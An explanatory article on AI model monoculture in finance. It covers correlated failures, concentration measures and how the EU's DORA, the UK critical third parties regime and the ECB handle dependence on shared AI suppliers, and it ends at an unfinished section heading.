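# Concentration limits and diversity requirements as remedies for AI model monoculture

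## What AI monoculture is and which rules could reduce it

AI monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same AI model or on models that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk that one pest or disease destroys the whole harvest. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formally modeled the concept in 2021, and economists, philosophers and financial regulators have since applied the concept to lending, hiring and trading.

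General-purpose AI models make monoculture more likely because few firms can afford to build them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, estimated that developing a leading model costs up to hundreds of millions of US dollars. It warned that a fault in one widely used model could make finance, health care and other critical sectors vulnerable at the same time.

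Suppose ten banks screen loan applications with the same model, which wrongly rejects one in ten creditworthy applicants, perhaps because it misreads seasonal income. Anyone it wrongly rejects at one bank will also be rejected at the other nine, so one in ten creditworthy applicants cannot borrow from any of them. If each bank instead used its own model, with the same error rate but independent errors, the chance that all ten would wrongly reject the same creditworthy applicant would be 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. The rate of joint failure expected from systems that fail independently is called the independence baseline, and joint failure above it is called correlated failure. Systemic exclusion occurs when every decision-maker rejects the same person because their systems agree.

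How much harm this does is disputed. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have overstated it. Their main argument is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up jobless whether or not employers share a ranking. But they accept that varied algorithms improve a person's chances if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Lending often works more like that, so the loan example is a fair one.

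### What can fail at the same time

The supplier, meaning the firm a user contracts with for a model or computing, may become unavailable. This firm can be the model's developer, the organisation that trained it, or a reseller of the developer's work. An outage at the ten banks' common supplier stops all ten loan desks at once, and a change of terms or a withdrawn product can do the same more slowly. The business magazine Raconteur points to UK banks' restricted access to Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic. The British government's AI adviser called the restriction a wake-up call. The damage depends on substitutability, or how easily a user can replace a supplier without losing an important function. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) treats reliance on a few AI providers as most dangerous where firms cannot migrate quickly. European Central Bank research,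 which EconoTimes covered in *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), found that common technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they used it for different tasks.

A shared error or weakness is harder to notice, because every system keeps running. If the banks' model underrates the risk of some class of borrower, all ten banks will make the same kind of bad loans. The Bank of England describes how a common weakness can lead many firms to misprice credit in this way. An attacker may also be able to exploit a shared weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that a single hostile prompt or unusual case can cause every AI agent built on one model to fail, and that the resulting agreement looks like reliability. According to the "component-sharing hypothesis", which *Monoculture Robust Learning*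 (2026) discusses, different models will also tend to fail the same people if they share training data or a foundation model (a large general model that firms adapt to particular uses).

Finally, models may share a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations. A shared disposition can cause harm even when no single action is a mistake. A trading model that sells when prices drop sharply may protect the bank that runs it, but if ten banks run models with that tendency, their sales push prices down further. The Bank of England has warned of this pattern, and so has Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, in a speech that The Brussels Times reported in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Dispositions can also concern values. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models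 to behave, acknowledges that imperfect training could leave a version of Claude with harmful values, and that people must be able to correct these before they spread. The company also worries that a model in conversation with so many people at once could make their views more alike.

Researchers have to measure errors and dispositions differently. They can count errors by comparing a model's predictions with a known right answer, such as whether the borrower repaid. Whether ten banks should have sold as prices fell has no known right answer, so to measure dispositions, researchers have to put the models in the same situation and compare what they do.

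### The families of remedy

A concentration limit caps one supplier's share of use or of a market. Hedden and Raghavan cite a blunt version from Creel and Hellman (2022), who proposed to outlaw the dominance of one company, or of one company's algorithm, over an entire sector of hiring or lending. In the loan example, a cap of 20 per cent would spread the ten banks over at least five suppliers, so an outage at one would stop at most two loan desks instead of ten. A cap reliably reduces the effect of outages, but its effect on shared errors depends on what the suppliers sell. A cap on companies would still allow all five to resell the same model, which a cap on algorithms would prevent.

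A diversity requirement requires a user or a sector to rely on more than one supplier, model or design. A large purchaser can also impose one on itself by buying from several developers. Requiring only a second supplier is meant to limit the harm if one becomes unavailable, much like a cap. A stricter rule can require different designs, to reduce shared errors and, at least in principle, shared dispositions. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), an economic analysis of AI in financial markets, proposes a rule of this stricter kind, under which regulators would require the most important financial institutions to vary their training data, model architectures or retraining schedules. The institutions might also report a "model diversity ratio" beside their existing risk figures.

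The same analysis raises two difficulties. The first is that measuring similarity in real time requires access to the internals of proprietary models. This looks less serious, at least for errors, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated how far the errors of several proprietary models coincide using only their verdicts on a few hundred test cases with trusted answers. A supervisor could give the banks' models a common test in much the same way, though a fixed test would reveal less about trading models under stress. The second difficulty comes from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which has cautioned that an overly prescriptive mandate could make institutions more alike by narrowing the range of algorithms they may use. A list of approved designs would carry this risk.

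Under a duty to assess and disclose dependence, an institution still chooses its own supplier, but it must find out what it relies on and how fast it could switch, and report this to a supervisor. Such duties mainly address the risk that a supplier becomes unavailable. They could also help with shared errors, but only if institutions disclose the underlying model as well as the supplier's name. A supervisor with disclosures from ten banks can then see that all ten use the same model, which no bank can see from its own records. The Bank of England observes that firms can lack both the information and the incentive to weigh how their choices affect the whole system, so even a bank that knew might do little about it.

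Antitrust law affects which suppliers users can choose from. Authorities can block mergers or act against conduct that shuts rivals out, and more rivals should give users more alternatives when one supplier fails or imposes worse terms. But the law aims to protect competition, and firms that compete hard may still copy the most successful design. Antitrust therefore directly addresses the risk that a model becomes unavailable, but it addresses shared errors and dispositions only if the additional firms build models that behave differently.

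Some proposals leave the monoculture in place and treat its effects. Mayrink Verdun, Tsuzuki and colleagues, in *AI Technologies*, recommend systematic human appeal and review, which would give the misjudged loan applicant a second hearing. Market design can also treat the effects of dispositions that models share. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets in which language models act for the shippers, found extreme agreement among the models on the first day. How long the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the mix of models.

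### Counting suppliers and measuring behaviour

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A market with a single supplier has an index of 10,000. A market with five equal suppliers has an index of 5 × 400 = 2,000, still above the 1,800 threshold over which US agencies class a market as highly concentrated. Under their merger guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission presume harm to competition when a merger adds more than 100 points in such a market. A merger between two of the five equal suppliers would add 800.

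The index does not measure what the products do. If the five suppliers all resell one developer's model, the index is 2,000 for suppliers and 10,000 for developers, and the ten banks refuse the same applicants as before. The index can also overstate uniformity. Hedden and Raghavan point out that one firm could combine many different algorithms into one system, which would pool information at least as well as separate firms do, though they doubt this is feasible. Even an index computed on developers rests on the assumption that models from different providers differ in the ways that matter. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) identify this assumption as common and test it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

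A measure of behaviour starts from errors. Suppose that *n* models each make errors with the same variance *v*, and that every pair of errors has the same correlation *r*. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this set-up for teams of AI agents. The variance of the sum of the errors then consists of *n* variances, each equal to *v*, and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

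*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent errors would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent models, the number of truly independent models that would bring the same averaging benefit:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The lending sector in effect averages the scores of its banks' models, although the banks themselves do not. When the models' errors are independent, one bank's excess caution offsets another's excess generosity, and the sector's overall lending is roughly right. When all the banks use one model, its errors are perfectly correlated across institutions, which is how *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the standard concern. Then *r* is 1, and the formula gives 1 for any number of banks.

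The table sets the two measures side by side for equal suppliers, each with a different model.

| Suppliers | HHI | Effective number, *r* = 0 | Effective number, *r* = 0.2 | Effective number, *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 3.57 | 1.56 |
| Ever more | towards 0 | no ceiling | towards 5 | towards 1.67 |

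Moving from one supplier to five cuts the HHI by four fifths, but with *r* at 0.6 it raises the effective number only from 1 to about 1.5. Further suppliers add little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here. A value of 0.6 is plausible. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.56 among three AI judges from different developers, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) rated five language models as worth roughly 1.6 independent ones.

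Having the five suppliers helps in an outage even if their models' errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1), provided that they do not all run on the same computing supplier. Similarity can even help, since a bank switches most easily to a model that behaves like the one it has lost. A rule that makes models easy to replace may therefore conflict with a rule meant to make their errors less correlated.

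For a refused applicant, the chance that every bank says no matters more than the sector's average error. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* contains a simple model that gives a rough idea of this chance, which pairwise correlation does not determine. It assumes that with probability *r* all the banks' models are right or wrong together, and that otherwise they err independently. With five models, *r* = 0.6 and a wrongful refusal rate of 10 per cent, all five refuse a sound applicant with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1⁵, or about 6 per cent. The figure would be 10 per cent with a single shared model and one in 100,000 with five independent ones. Adding suppliers would leave it at about 6 per cent if *r* stayed the same.

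The formula's two assumptions rarely hold exactly. Equal variance fails when some models err much more often than others, and a single common correlation fails when some models are near copies. Suppose three of five models are identical and the other two are independent of everything. The average correlation is 0.3 and the effective number is about 2.3, but a user who spotted the copies and counted them as one would have three independent models. The ceiling of 1/*r* also assumes that each new supplier resembles the existing ones as much as they resemble one another, so a developer with really different data or methods could raise the effective number above that ceiling.

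Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On one set of test cases, their three leading judges had an effective number of 1.41 and a majority accuracy of 93.3 per cent. A mixed panel of eleven, with weaker models added, had a higher effective number, 3.83, but a lower accuracy, 91.5 per cent. A diversity rule that pushed users towards weaker models could similarly increase independence while reducing accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers altered the reference answers so that wrong majorities clustered where a biased subgroup of judges had voted together. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which a regulator relying on that number alone would have recorded as an improvement, even though the majority verdicts became less reliable.

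## The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, requires financial firms to assess and disclose their dependence on technology suppliers. It has applied since 17 January 2025 to twenty kinds of firm, including banks, insurers, trading venues and credit rating agencies. It aims to keep financial services running when information and communications technology (ICT) fails or is attacked.

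The Act has no rules specific to AI, but it defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A model that a bank accesses over the internet fits this definition. One that the bank downloads and runs on its own machines fits less well, because nobody is providing an ongoing service, though the bank would still have to list it among its software.

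Article 3 defines ICT concentration risk as dependence on one critical supplier, or several related ones, whose "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall" could stop a firm from carrying out critical functions, cause it large losses or endanger the EU's financial stability. "Other type of shortfall" is broad enough to cover a model that stays available but assesses borrowers incorrectly. However, the duties that follow deal almost entirely with interruptions, security and the ability to leave a supplier.

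### What a bank must do before it signs

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI tool that screens loan applications. Under Article 28, it must decide whether the tool supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with the law. Lending would normally qualify. The bank must also check that the seller is suitable, look for conflicts of interest and assess whether the contract could add to concentration risk. If the function is critical or important, the bank must tell its supervisor about the planned contract in good time.

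For critical functions, Article 29 requires the bank to establish whether the seller is "not easily substitutable". The article does not define this phrase, but the Act's criteria for supervising the largest suppliers list factors that make a supplier hard to replace, including a lack of real alternatives, proprietary technology, and the cost, time and risk of moving data and workloads. By these criteria, a loan-screening tool with a dozen rivals could still be hard to replace, for example if the bank has set its lending thresholds around the tool's scores and would have to test any new tool for months.

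The bank must also check whether it would have several contracts for critical functions with the same supplier or with "closely connected" suppliers. The Act does not define "closely connected". Suppliers under common ownership are the obvious case, but it is much less clear that two independent suppliers are closely connected because they buy from the same AI developer. The bank must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers, against its business needs and resilience strategy.

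Subcontracting matters for AI because many sellers build their products on a model that another company trained. If the contract allows the seller to subcontract work that supports a critical function, the bank must weigh the benefits and risks, particularly where the subcontractor is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are. It must also consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would prevent it from monitoring the service or prevent its supervisor from supervising the bank. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) specifies what firms must determine and assess in such cases.

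Finally, the bank needs an exit strategy. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, and test the plan. The contract must include a transition period during which the current supplier keeps providing the service. The strategy must cover a decline in the quality of the service as well as the supplier's failure. That last requirement is the closest the Act comes to addressing model behaviour, since a developer can replace a model with a worse version while the service stays up. But it concerns the quality of one supplier's service over time, and a bank can meet it without knowing whether its supplier's model makes the same mistakes as other suppliers' models.

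### Whether the Act caps dependence

A bank that completes all these steps and finds its supplier irreplaceable may still sign the contract. The Act sets no limit on the share of a bank's technology that one supplier may provide, or on a supplier's share of the sector. The European Union's legislators wrote in recital 67 of the Act's preamble that strict limits were not appropriate "at this stage" because rigid caps might hinder business and restrict the freedom to contract.

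The Act does prohibit financial firms from using certain suppliers. They may only contract with suppliers that meet appropriate information security standards, and they may only use a critical supplier from outside the EU if it sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated critical. Since the Act includes these prohibitions, the lack of a cap was a deliberate choice.

The Act also contains no diversity requirement. Under Article 6(9), firms "may" define a multi-vendor strategy that shows their key dependencies and explains their mix of suppliers. The Commission's original 2020 proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, made this a compulsory part of every firm's digital resilience strategy. The Council and the European Parliament adopted their negotiating positions in late 2021, according to *Digital operational resilience* by the law firm Freshfields, and the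 final law made the multi-vendor strategy optional.

The change reduced diversity less than it might seem, because even the compulsory version only required a firm to describe its dependencies and give reasons for them. A bank that bought everything from one supplier could have complied by explaining why. The proposal also rejected caps, in nearly the same words as the final recital. A footnote added that firms could complain to the competition authorities if a dominant supplier abused its position, which left the structure of the market to antitrust law.

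There is a reasonable case against capping each bank's use of any one supplier. A limit of 20 per cent would force even a small lender to spread its systems over five suppliers, each needing its own integration, security checks and exit plan. It would not guarantee variety across the sector, because ten banks could all choose the same five. A sector-wide cap would guarantee more variety, but someone would have to decide which banks must leave a popular supplier. The recital does not discuss these difficulties or estimate what a cap would cost or prevent. Its words "at this stage" leave the question open. The Commission must review the Act by 17 January 2028. The topics that Article 58 lists for the review include the criteria for designating critical suppliers, but not caps or the multi-vendor strategy.

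### The register and the critical suppliers

Article 29 applies to each firm separately, so it does not show supervisors when many banks have chosen the same supplier. To give supervisors a view of the whole sector, the Act requires every firm to keep a register of all its ICT service contracts, marking those that support critical or important functions. Each year firms report their new arrangements, the categories of supplier and the services and functions involved. Supervisors can demand the full register at any time.

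Implementing Regulation 2024/2956 sets the standard templates for the register, as the law firm Elvinger Hoss (2025) notes. The Act itself describes the register as a record of contracts and does not require firms to state which AI model or version a service uses.

The registers feed into a second layer of control, the direct oversight of critical suppliers by the three European Supervisory Authorities: the EU agencies for banking (EBA), for insurance and pensions (EIOPA) and for securities markets (ESMA). According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the agencies began by collecting data from the registers. They then assessed how critical each supplier was, using all four criteria in Article 31:

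- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale operational failure, given the number of firms it serves and their total assets;
- the importance of those firms to the financial system, including how many systemically important institutions depend on the supplier;
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors;
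- how hard the supplier would be to replace.

The third criterion matters most for AI because a developer that has no contract with any bank could still qualify if enough banks use products that depend on its services.

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. The other thirteen are Accenture, Bloomberg, Capgemini, Colt Technology Services, Equinix, FIS, IBM, InterXion, Kyndryl, LSEG Data and Risk, NTT DATA, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. *DORA* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, groups them into cloud companies, data centres, infrastructure and network companies, and suppliers of finance-specific technology.

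Several of these companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, also develop AI models. But the first list includes no company whose main business is developing them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. When a bank uses an OpenAI or Anthropic model through a listed cloud company, the agencies directly oversee the cloud company but not the developer. This could change, because the agencies must update the list every year and a supplier can apply to join it.

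For each critical supplier, one of the three agencies acts as Lead Overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and examine the supplier's security, continuity plans and arrangements for moving data elsewhere. It can also recommend changes, including changes to the terms of service that would prevent single points of failure or reduce the potential damage from concentration. A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, so it pays at most about half a per cent of one year's turnover in total.

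The penalty does not apply to a supplier that rejects a recommendation. Such a supplier has 60 days to explain why, and the Lead Overseer can publicly name it if the explanation is inadequate. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to suspend their use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, or to end their contracts. This power is the closest thing in the Act to a limit on dependence. Supervisors must give firms time to move and consider whether the order would itself interrupt their business. The power is therefore hard to use where dependence is greatest, because an order to leave a supplier that nobody can replace would cause much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

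### The first annual incident report

The Act also requires firms to report major ICT incidents. The three agencies published their first yearly overview, EIOPA's *ESAs Joint Report on major ICT-related incidents in 2025* (2026), on 3 June 2026. It covers 3,383 major incidents, an average of 0.18 per financial firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026). More than 60 per cent occurred in the credit sector and another 16 per cent in payments, according to NoCash's *ESAs publish first Report on major ICT incidents under DORA* (2026). Only 10 per cent concerned cybersecurity. The main causes were system failures and external events.

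Almost a third of the 3,383 incidents involved third parties. These include other entities as well as ICT suppliers, according to the summary by Spain's securities regulator, CNMV's *Report on major ICT-related incidents in the EU financial sector 2025* (2026), so suppliers can account for at most about 1,100 incidents. The agencies do not regard the total as a sign of structural weakness, because the direct effect on clients and transactions was generally limited, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Reporting practices differed between countries and sectors, so the figures are a rough first baseline.

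These totals show that failures at third parties are common, but not how often one failure hit many firms at once. A thousand reports could describe a thousand separate faults or a handful of large outages that many banks reported separately. The dates of the reports could help distinguish the two. The total averages about nine incidents a day. If firms failed independently and at a steady rate through the year, nearly all days would have between three and sixteen incidents, so a day with a hundred would point to a common cause. The Act requires the yearly report to cover the number and nature of incidents, their impact, the remedies and the costs, but not how many incidents share a cause.

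A more basic gap for AI is that an event counts as an incident only if it compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems. An outage at an AI supplier can meet this definition, and so can an attack that manipulates a model. A model that wrongly refuses the same creditworthy applicants all year does not, even if every bank in Europe uses it, because every system is working as designed.

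### Two products that depend on one model

A bank might buy two AI products for its lending business. Seller A's tool screens new applications. Seller B's tool checks the approved loans and flags any that look unsound, so the bank relies on it to catch the first tool's mistakes. The sellers have different owners, but both send the borrower's details to the same developer's model, which runs on the same cloud.

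The bank looks well diversified under the tests in Article 29(1). It has one contract with each seller, the sellers are not obviously connected, and each has several competitors. The bank discovers that the products share a developer and a cloud only when it examines the subcontractors. Article 29 requires it to do this for each contract but does not expressly require it to compare the results. However, Article 8 requires the bank to map the links between its ICT assets and document its dependence on suppliers, and Article 10 requires it to have ways of identifying potential single points of failure. A bank that took these duties seriously would find that both products stop working if either the developer or the cloud goes down.

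The bank could then improve its exit plans. If seller A's closest competitor uses the same model, switching to it would not help when the developer has an outage, so the bank should choose a fallback that uses a different developer and a different cloud. If many banks' registers show the same developer behind their products, the supervisory agencies could designate it as critical. The Act can therefore reveal a shared risk of outages and push the bank to prepare for it, although the bank may keep both products as they are.

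The result is different if the developer has released its model for anyone to download. Each seller could then run its own copy on the shared cloud. The developer would no longer be providing a service to either seller, so it would not be a subcontractor, and the Act would not require the bank to list it in the register. This omission would not matter for outages, because a failure at the developer would not affect the copies. But the copies would still make the same mistakes, and the only link between the sellers in the bank's records would be the shared cloud.

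Suppose the bank learns that both tools use the same model and persuades seller B to switch to one from another developer. How much this helps depends on how differently the two models behave. Say that each tool wrongly passes 10 per cent of unsound loans. If both passed the same ones, the second check would catch none of them, and 10 per cent would get through. If their errors were independent, only 1 per cent would. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, as assumed earlier for the five lenders, the share would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1², or 6.4 per cent. Either way, the bank would have gone from one developer to two, but it would not know whether it had removed nine tenths of the unsound loans that both tools pass or only about a third.

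The Act does not require anyone to check whether models from different suppliers share the same weaknesses. Under its testing rules, firms look for weaknesses in their own systems, using methods such as vulnerability scans, scenario tests and simulated attacks. Several firms can take part in a pooled test, but they test the security of one supplier they share. The Lead Overseer examines the quality of a critical supplier's services, but assesses each supplier separately.

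The Act's rules on backups show the same priorities. Firms must have redundant capacity, which protects them if a system stops but not if a model is faulty, because a second copy would have the same faults. The Act does require a different kind of backup in one case. A central securities depository, which keeps the records of who owns shares and bonds, must have a second processing site far enough from the first to have "a distinct risk profile". The second site must either perform critical functions identically to the first or provide enough service to meet the recovery targets. That makes sense for a power cut or a flood, but an AI model that performed identically at both sites would make the same errors at both.

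Exit plans may even encourage firms to choose similar models, since these are the easiest to switch to. A bank could comply fully with the Act by arranging a substitute that has the same weaknesses as its current model.

Article 32 could support a comparison of behaviour. It requires a committee of supervisors, the Oversight Forum, to draw up benchmarks for critical suppliers, which could in principle include a common test of the kind that Hossain and colleagues used. But the Act does not require such a test, and the benchmarks cover only designated suppliers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the first list.

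## Britain's critical third parties regime and central banks' warnings

Britain, where the EU's Act does not apply, has its own law for suppliers that many financial firms share. The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, can designate such a supplier as a critical third party, and the financial regulators can then impose rules on it directly. HM Treasury (2024) traces the regime to a conclusion by the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the whole financial system. The government announced its plans in 2022, and Parliament passed the framework in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Three regulators share the work: the Bank; its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

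### The test, the duties and the powers

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. It must consider how far essential financial activities depend on those services, and the number and type of firms that use them. It might be able to designate a supplier whose model the largest banks all relied on to approve mortgages. It probably could not designate one whose loan-screening model was shared by ten small lenders, even if the model led all ten to refuse the same applicants.

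The designation process usually starts with a recommendation from a regulator. According to the law firm Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, if the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier to begin a three-month stage, and the whole process takes about six months. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation and can later remove a designation, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*.

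A designated supplier must identify and manage risks to its systemic services, meaning those whose disruption could affect the whole financial system. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (Compare the Cloud, 2026) lists the main obligations. The supplier must test how it would cope with severe scenarios, assess its own compliance, and report incidents in phases to the regulators and the affected firms. The regulators can also order a review by an outside expert. Other rules cover governance, cyber security and the supplier's own supply chain. The supplier must also prepare for the end of a service, including an orderly transfer to another provider, which should make the supplier somewhat easier to replace.

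The regulators can write and enforce rules, demand information and open investigations. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly or restrict the services it provides to financial firms. They can also require a supplier to make changes, which the EU's Lead Overseer can only recommend.

Britain's incident reports could also provide information missing from the EU's yearly totals, which do not show how many incidents share a cause. A designated supplier reports its own failure, so the regulators learn of the common cause directly.

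The regulators accept that many firms depend on the same supplier, and try to make that supplier less likely to fail because a failure could be so widespread. They don't limit how many firms may depend on one supplier or require any firm to use a second. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that where the same suppliers serve thousands of firms, "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". That is also an argument for reducing the dependence itself, but the regime leaves each firm to manage its own suppliers. Designation might increase concentration if firms took it as a mark of quality, so the rules forbid suppliers to present it as an endorsement.

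### Nine suppliers and no specialist AI developer

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, eighteen months after the regime came into force. They cover one subsidiary each of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added five more companies, according to the journalist Declan Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). They are BlackRock, an asset manager that also sells investment software; Bloomberg, a data company; and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment and other financial technology. The four cloud companies and Bloomberg are the five of these nine that are also on the EU's list of critical suppliers.

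The British list includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop AI models, but no company whose main business is developing them. The three companies' designations may not cover their models, because oversight applies only to specific systemic services. Regulators could supervise a company's cloud hosting without supervising the model it sells through the same cloud.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury has designated cloud companies. Designation takes about six months, so the Treasury could meet the deadline for an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic only if it had begun the process by the summer. The law does not cap the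 number of designations, but the government expects to make few because it wants to cover only the most systemic services.

Designating a developer would help most with outages. The developer would have to test its recovery plans, and British regulators would hear about a failure even if the banks had bought their tools from several resellers. Designation would do little about shared errors, because the British regime, like the EU's Act, deals with the resilience of services and does not require anyone to compare errors across suppliers' models.

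Form3, one of the nine, has diversified without a rule requiring it. It runs its payment services on several cloud suppliers at once, so that payments can continue if one cloud fails.

### What the 2026 survey found

Most of the evidence on how far British finance depends on outside AI comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA have run four times. The latest edition, the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and that 105 completed the full survey.

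Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2022. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, or most important to the business, the share rose from 35 per cent in 2024 to 53 per cent, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Highly material systems fell from 16 to 7 per cent of the total over the same period because firms reported many more minor ones. The number of highly material systems still rose, so the number from outside suppliers must have grown by at least half.

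This growth covers only the firms that answered, and growth across the sector may differ. The survey was voluntary, and the regulators warned that changes in respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons with earlier years. The ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43 per cent of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten or fewer systems. If one or two of the largest users had not replied, the percentages could have been quite different.

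The three largest suppliers of cloud and computing accounted for 79 per cent of reported relationships for those services. Even if their shares were equal, which gives the lowest possible HHI, they would contribute about 2,080 points to the index, above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. A count of relationships is a crude substitute for market share, but computing is almost certainly concentrated.

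Models looked less concentrated than cloud services in the regulators' latest comparable figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three suppliers provided 73 per cent of cloud services, 44 per cent of models and 33 per cent of data. The figure for models may understate dependence on developers if it counts resellers of the same model separately.

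Firms often know too little about outside systems to see such overlaps. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had developed themselves, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, which 54 per cent selected, was applying their usual model checks to suppliers' models. Forty per cent rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern now, and 63 per cent expected it to be one over the next one to three years.

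For now, people still act as intermediaries between most of these systems and customers. In the full survey, 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. A loan officer who reviews a model's advice can catch some of its errors, but if ten banks received the same wrong advice, it would still push their loan officers in the same direction.

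The survey also allows a rough estimate of what a concentration limit would require. If no computing supplier could hold more than 20 per cent of relationships, the three largest could keep at most 60 per cent between them. At least 19 per cent of all relationships would have to move to other suppliers, whose combined share would rise from 21 per cent to at least 40 per cent. Moving that many would be risky, and some of the smaller suppliers might be less reliable than the ones they replaced. A regulator worried about outages therefore has good reason to try oversight first. The case against a cap is weaker for models, because the 2024 shares were lower and firms may have less to move.

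### The European Central Bank moves from monitoring to oversight

The European Central Bank (ECB) has become more willing to intervene over the past two years. In May 2024 it listed over-reliance on a limited number of suppliers among the risks of AI but recommended only close monitoring. It would consider new rules if market failures appeared that existing financial regulation could not handle, according to the Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). The ECB judged that European financial firms were then at an early stage of adopting AI.

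*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*, ECB research of 18 November 2026, called for better data on the use of AI, stronger oversight of critical suppliers, and changes to market safeguards and to what supervisors can do, according to EconoTimes. The reported remedies do not include a cap on any supplier or a requirement to use different models.

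According to the paper, banks depend directly on a concentrated group of model and cloud suppliers and are also exposed through the companies they deal with, whose businesses AI is changing. This indirect exposure helps explain why a rule on banks' own purchases would not be enough. If a bank spread its own systems over five developers while most of its business borrowers ran their operations on one, a long outage at that developer could still leave the bank with late repayments from many borrowers at once. A diversity requirement for banks would not reduce this exposure. Better data would at least reveal it, and oversight of the developer would reduce the risk for both the bank and its borrowers.

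Better data would also make stronger remedies possible later, because a supervisor cannot enforce a cap on a developer without knowing which products contain its models.

Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, made a broader argument in a speech in Venice on 17 June 2026, reported by The Next Web (2026). She said the main danger was the financial instability AI could cause, not the technology itself, and called for a coordinated international response. She said that "we cannot stop artificial intelligence", even with sound regulation, but that Europe could prepare. Her proposals included careful oversight and a European capital markets union, which would join up the EU's national investment markets. A larger common market might help Europe absorb a shock, but it would not make banks' models more diverse.

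### The industry's case for choice

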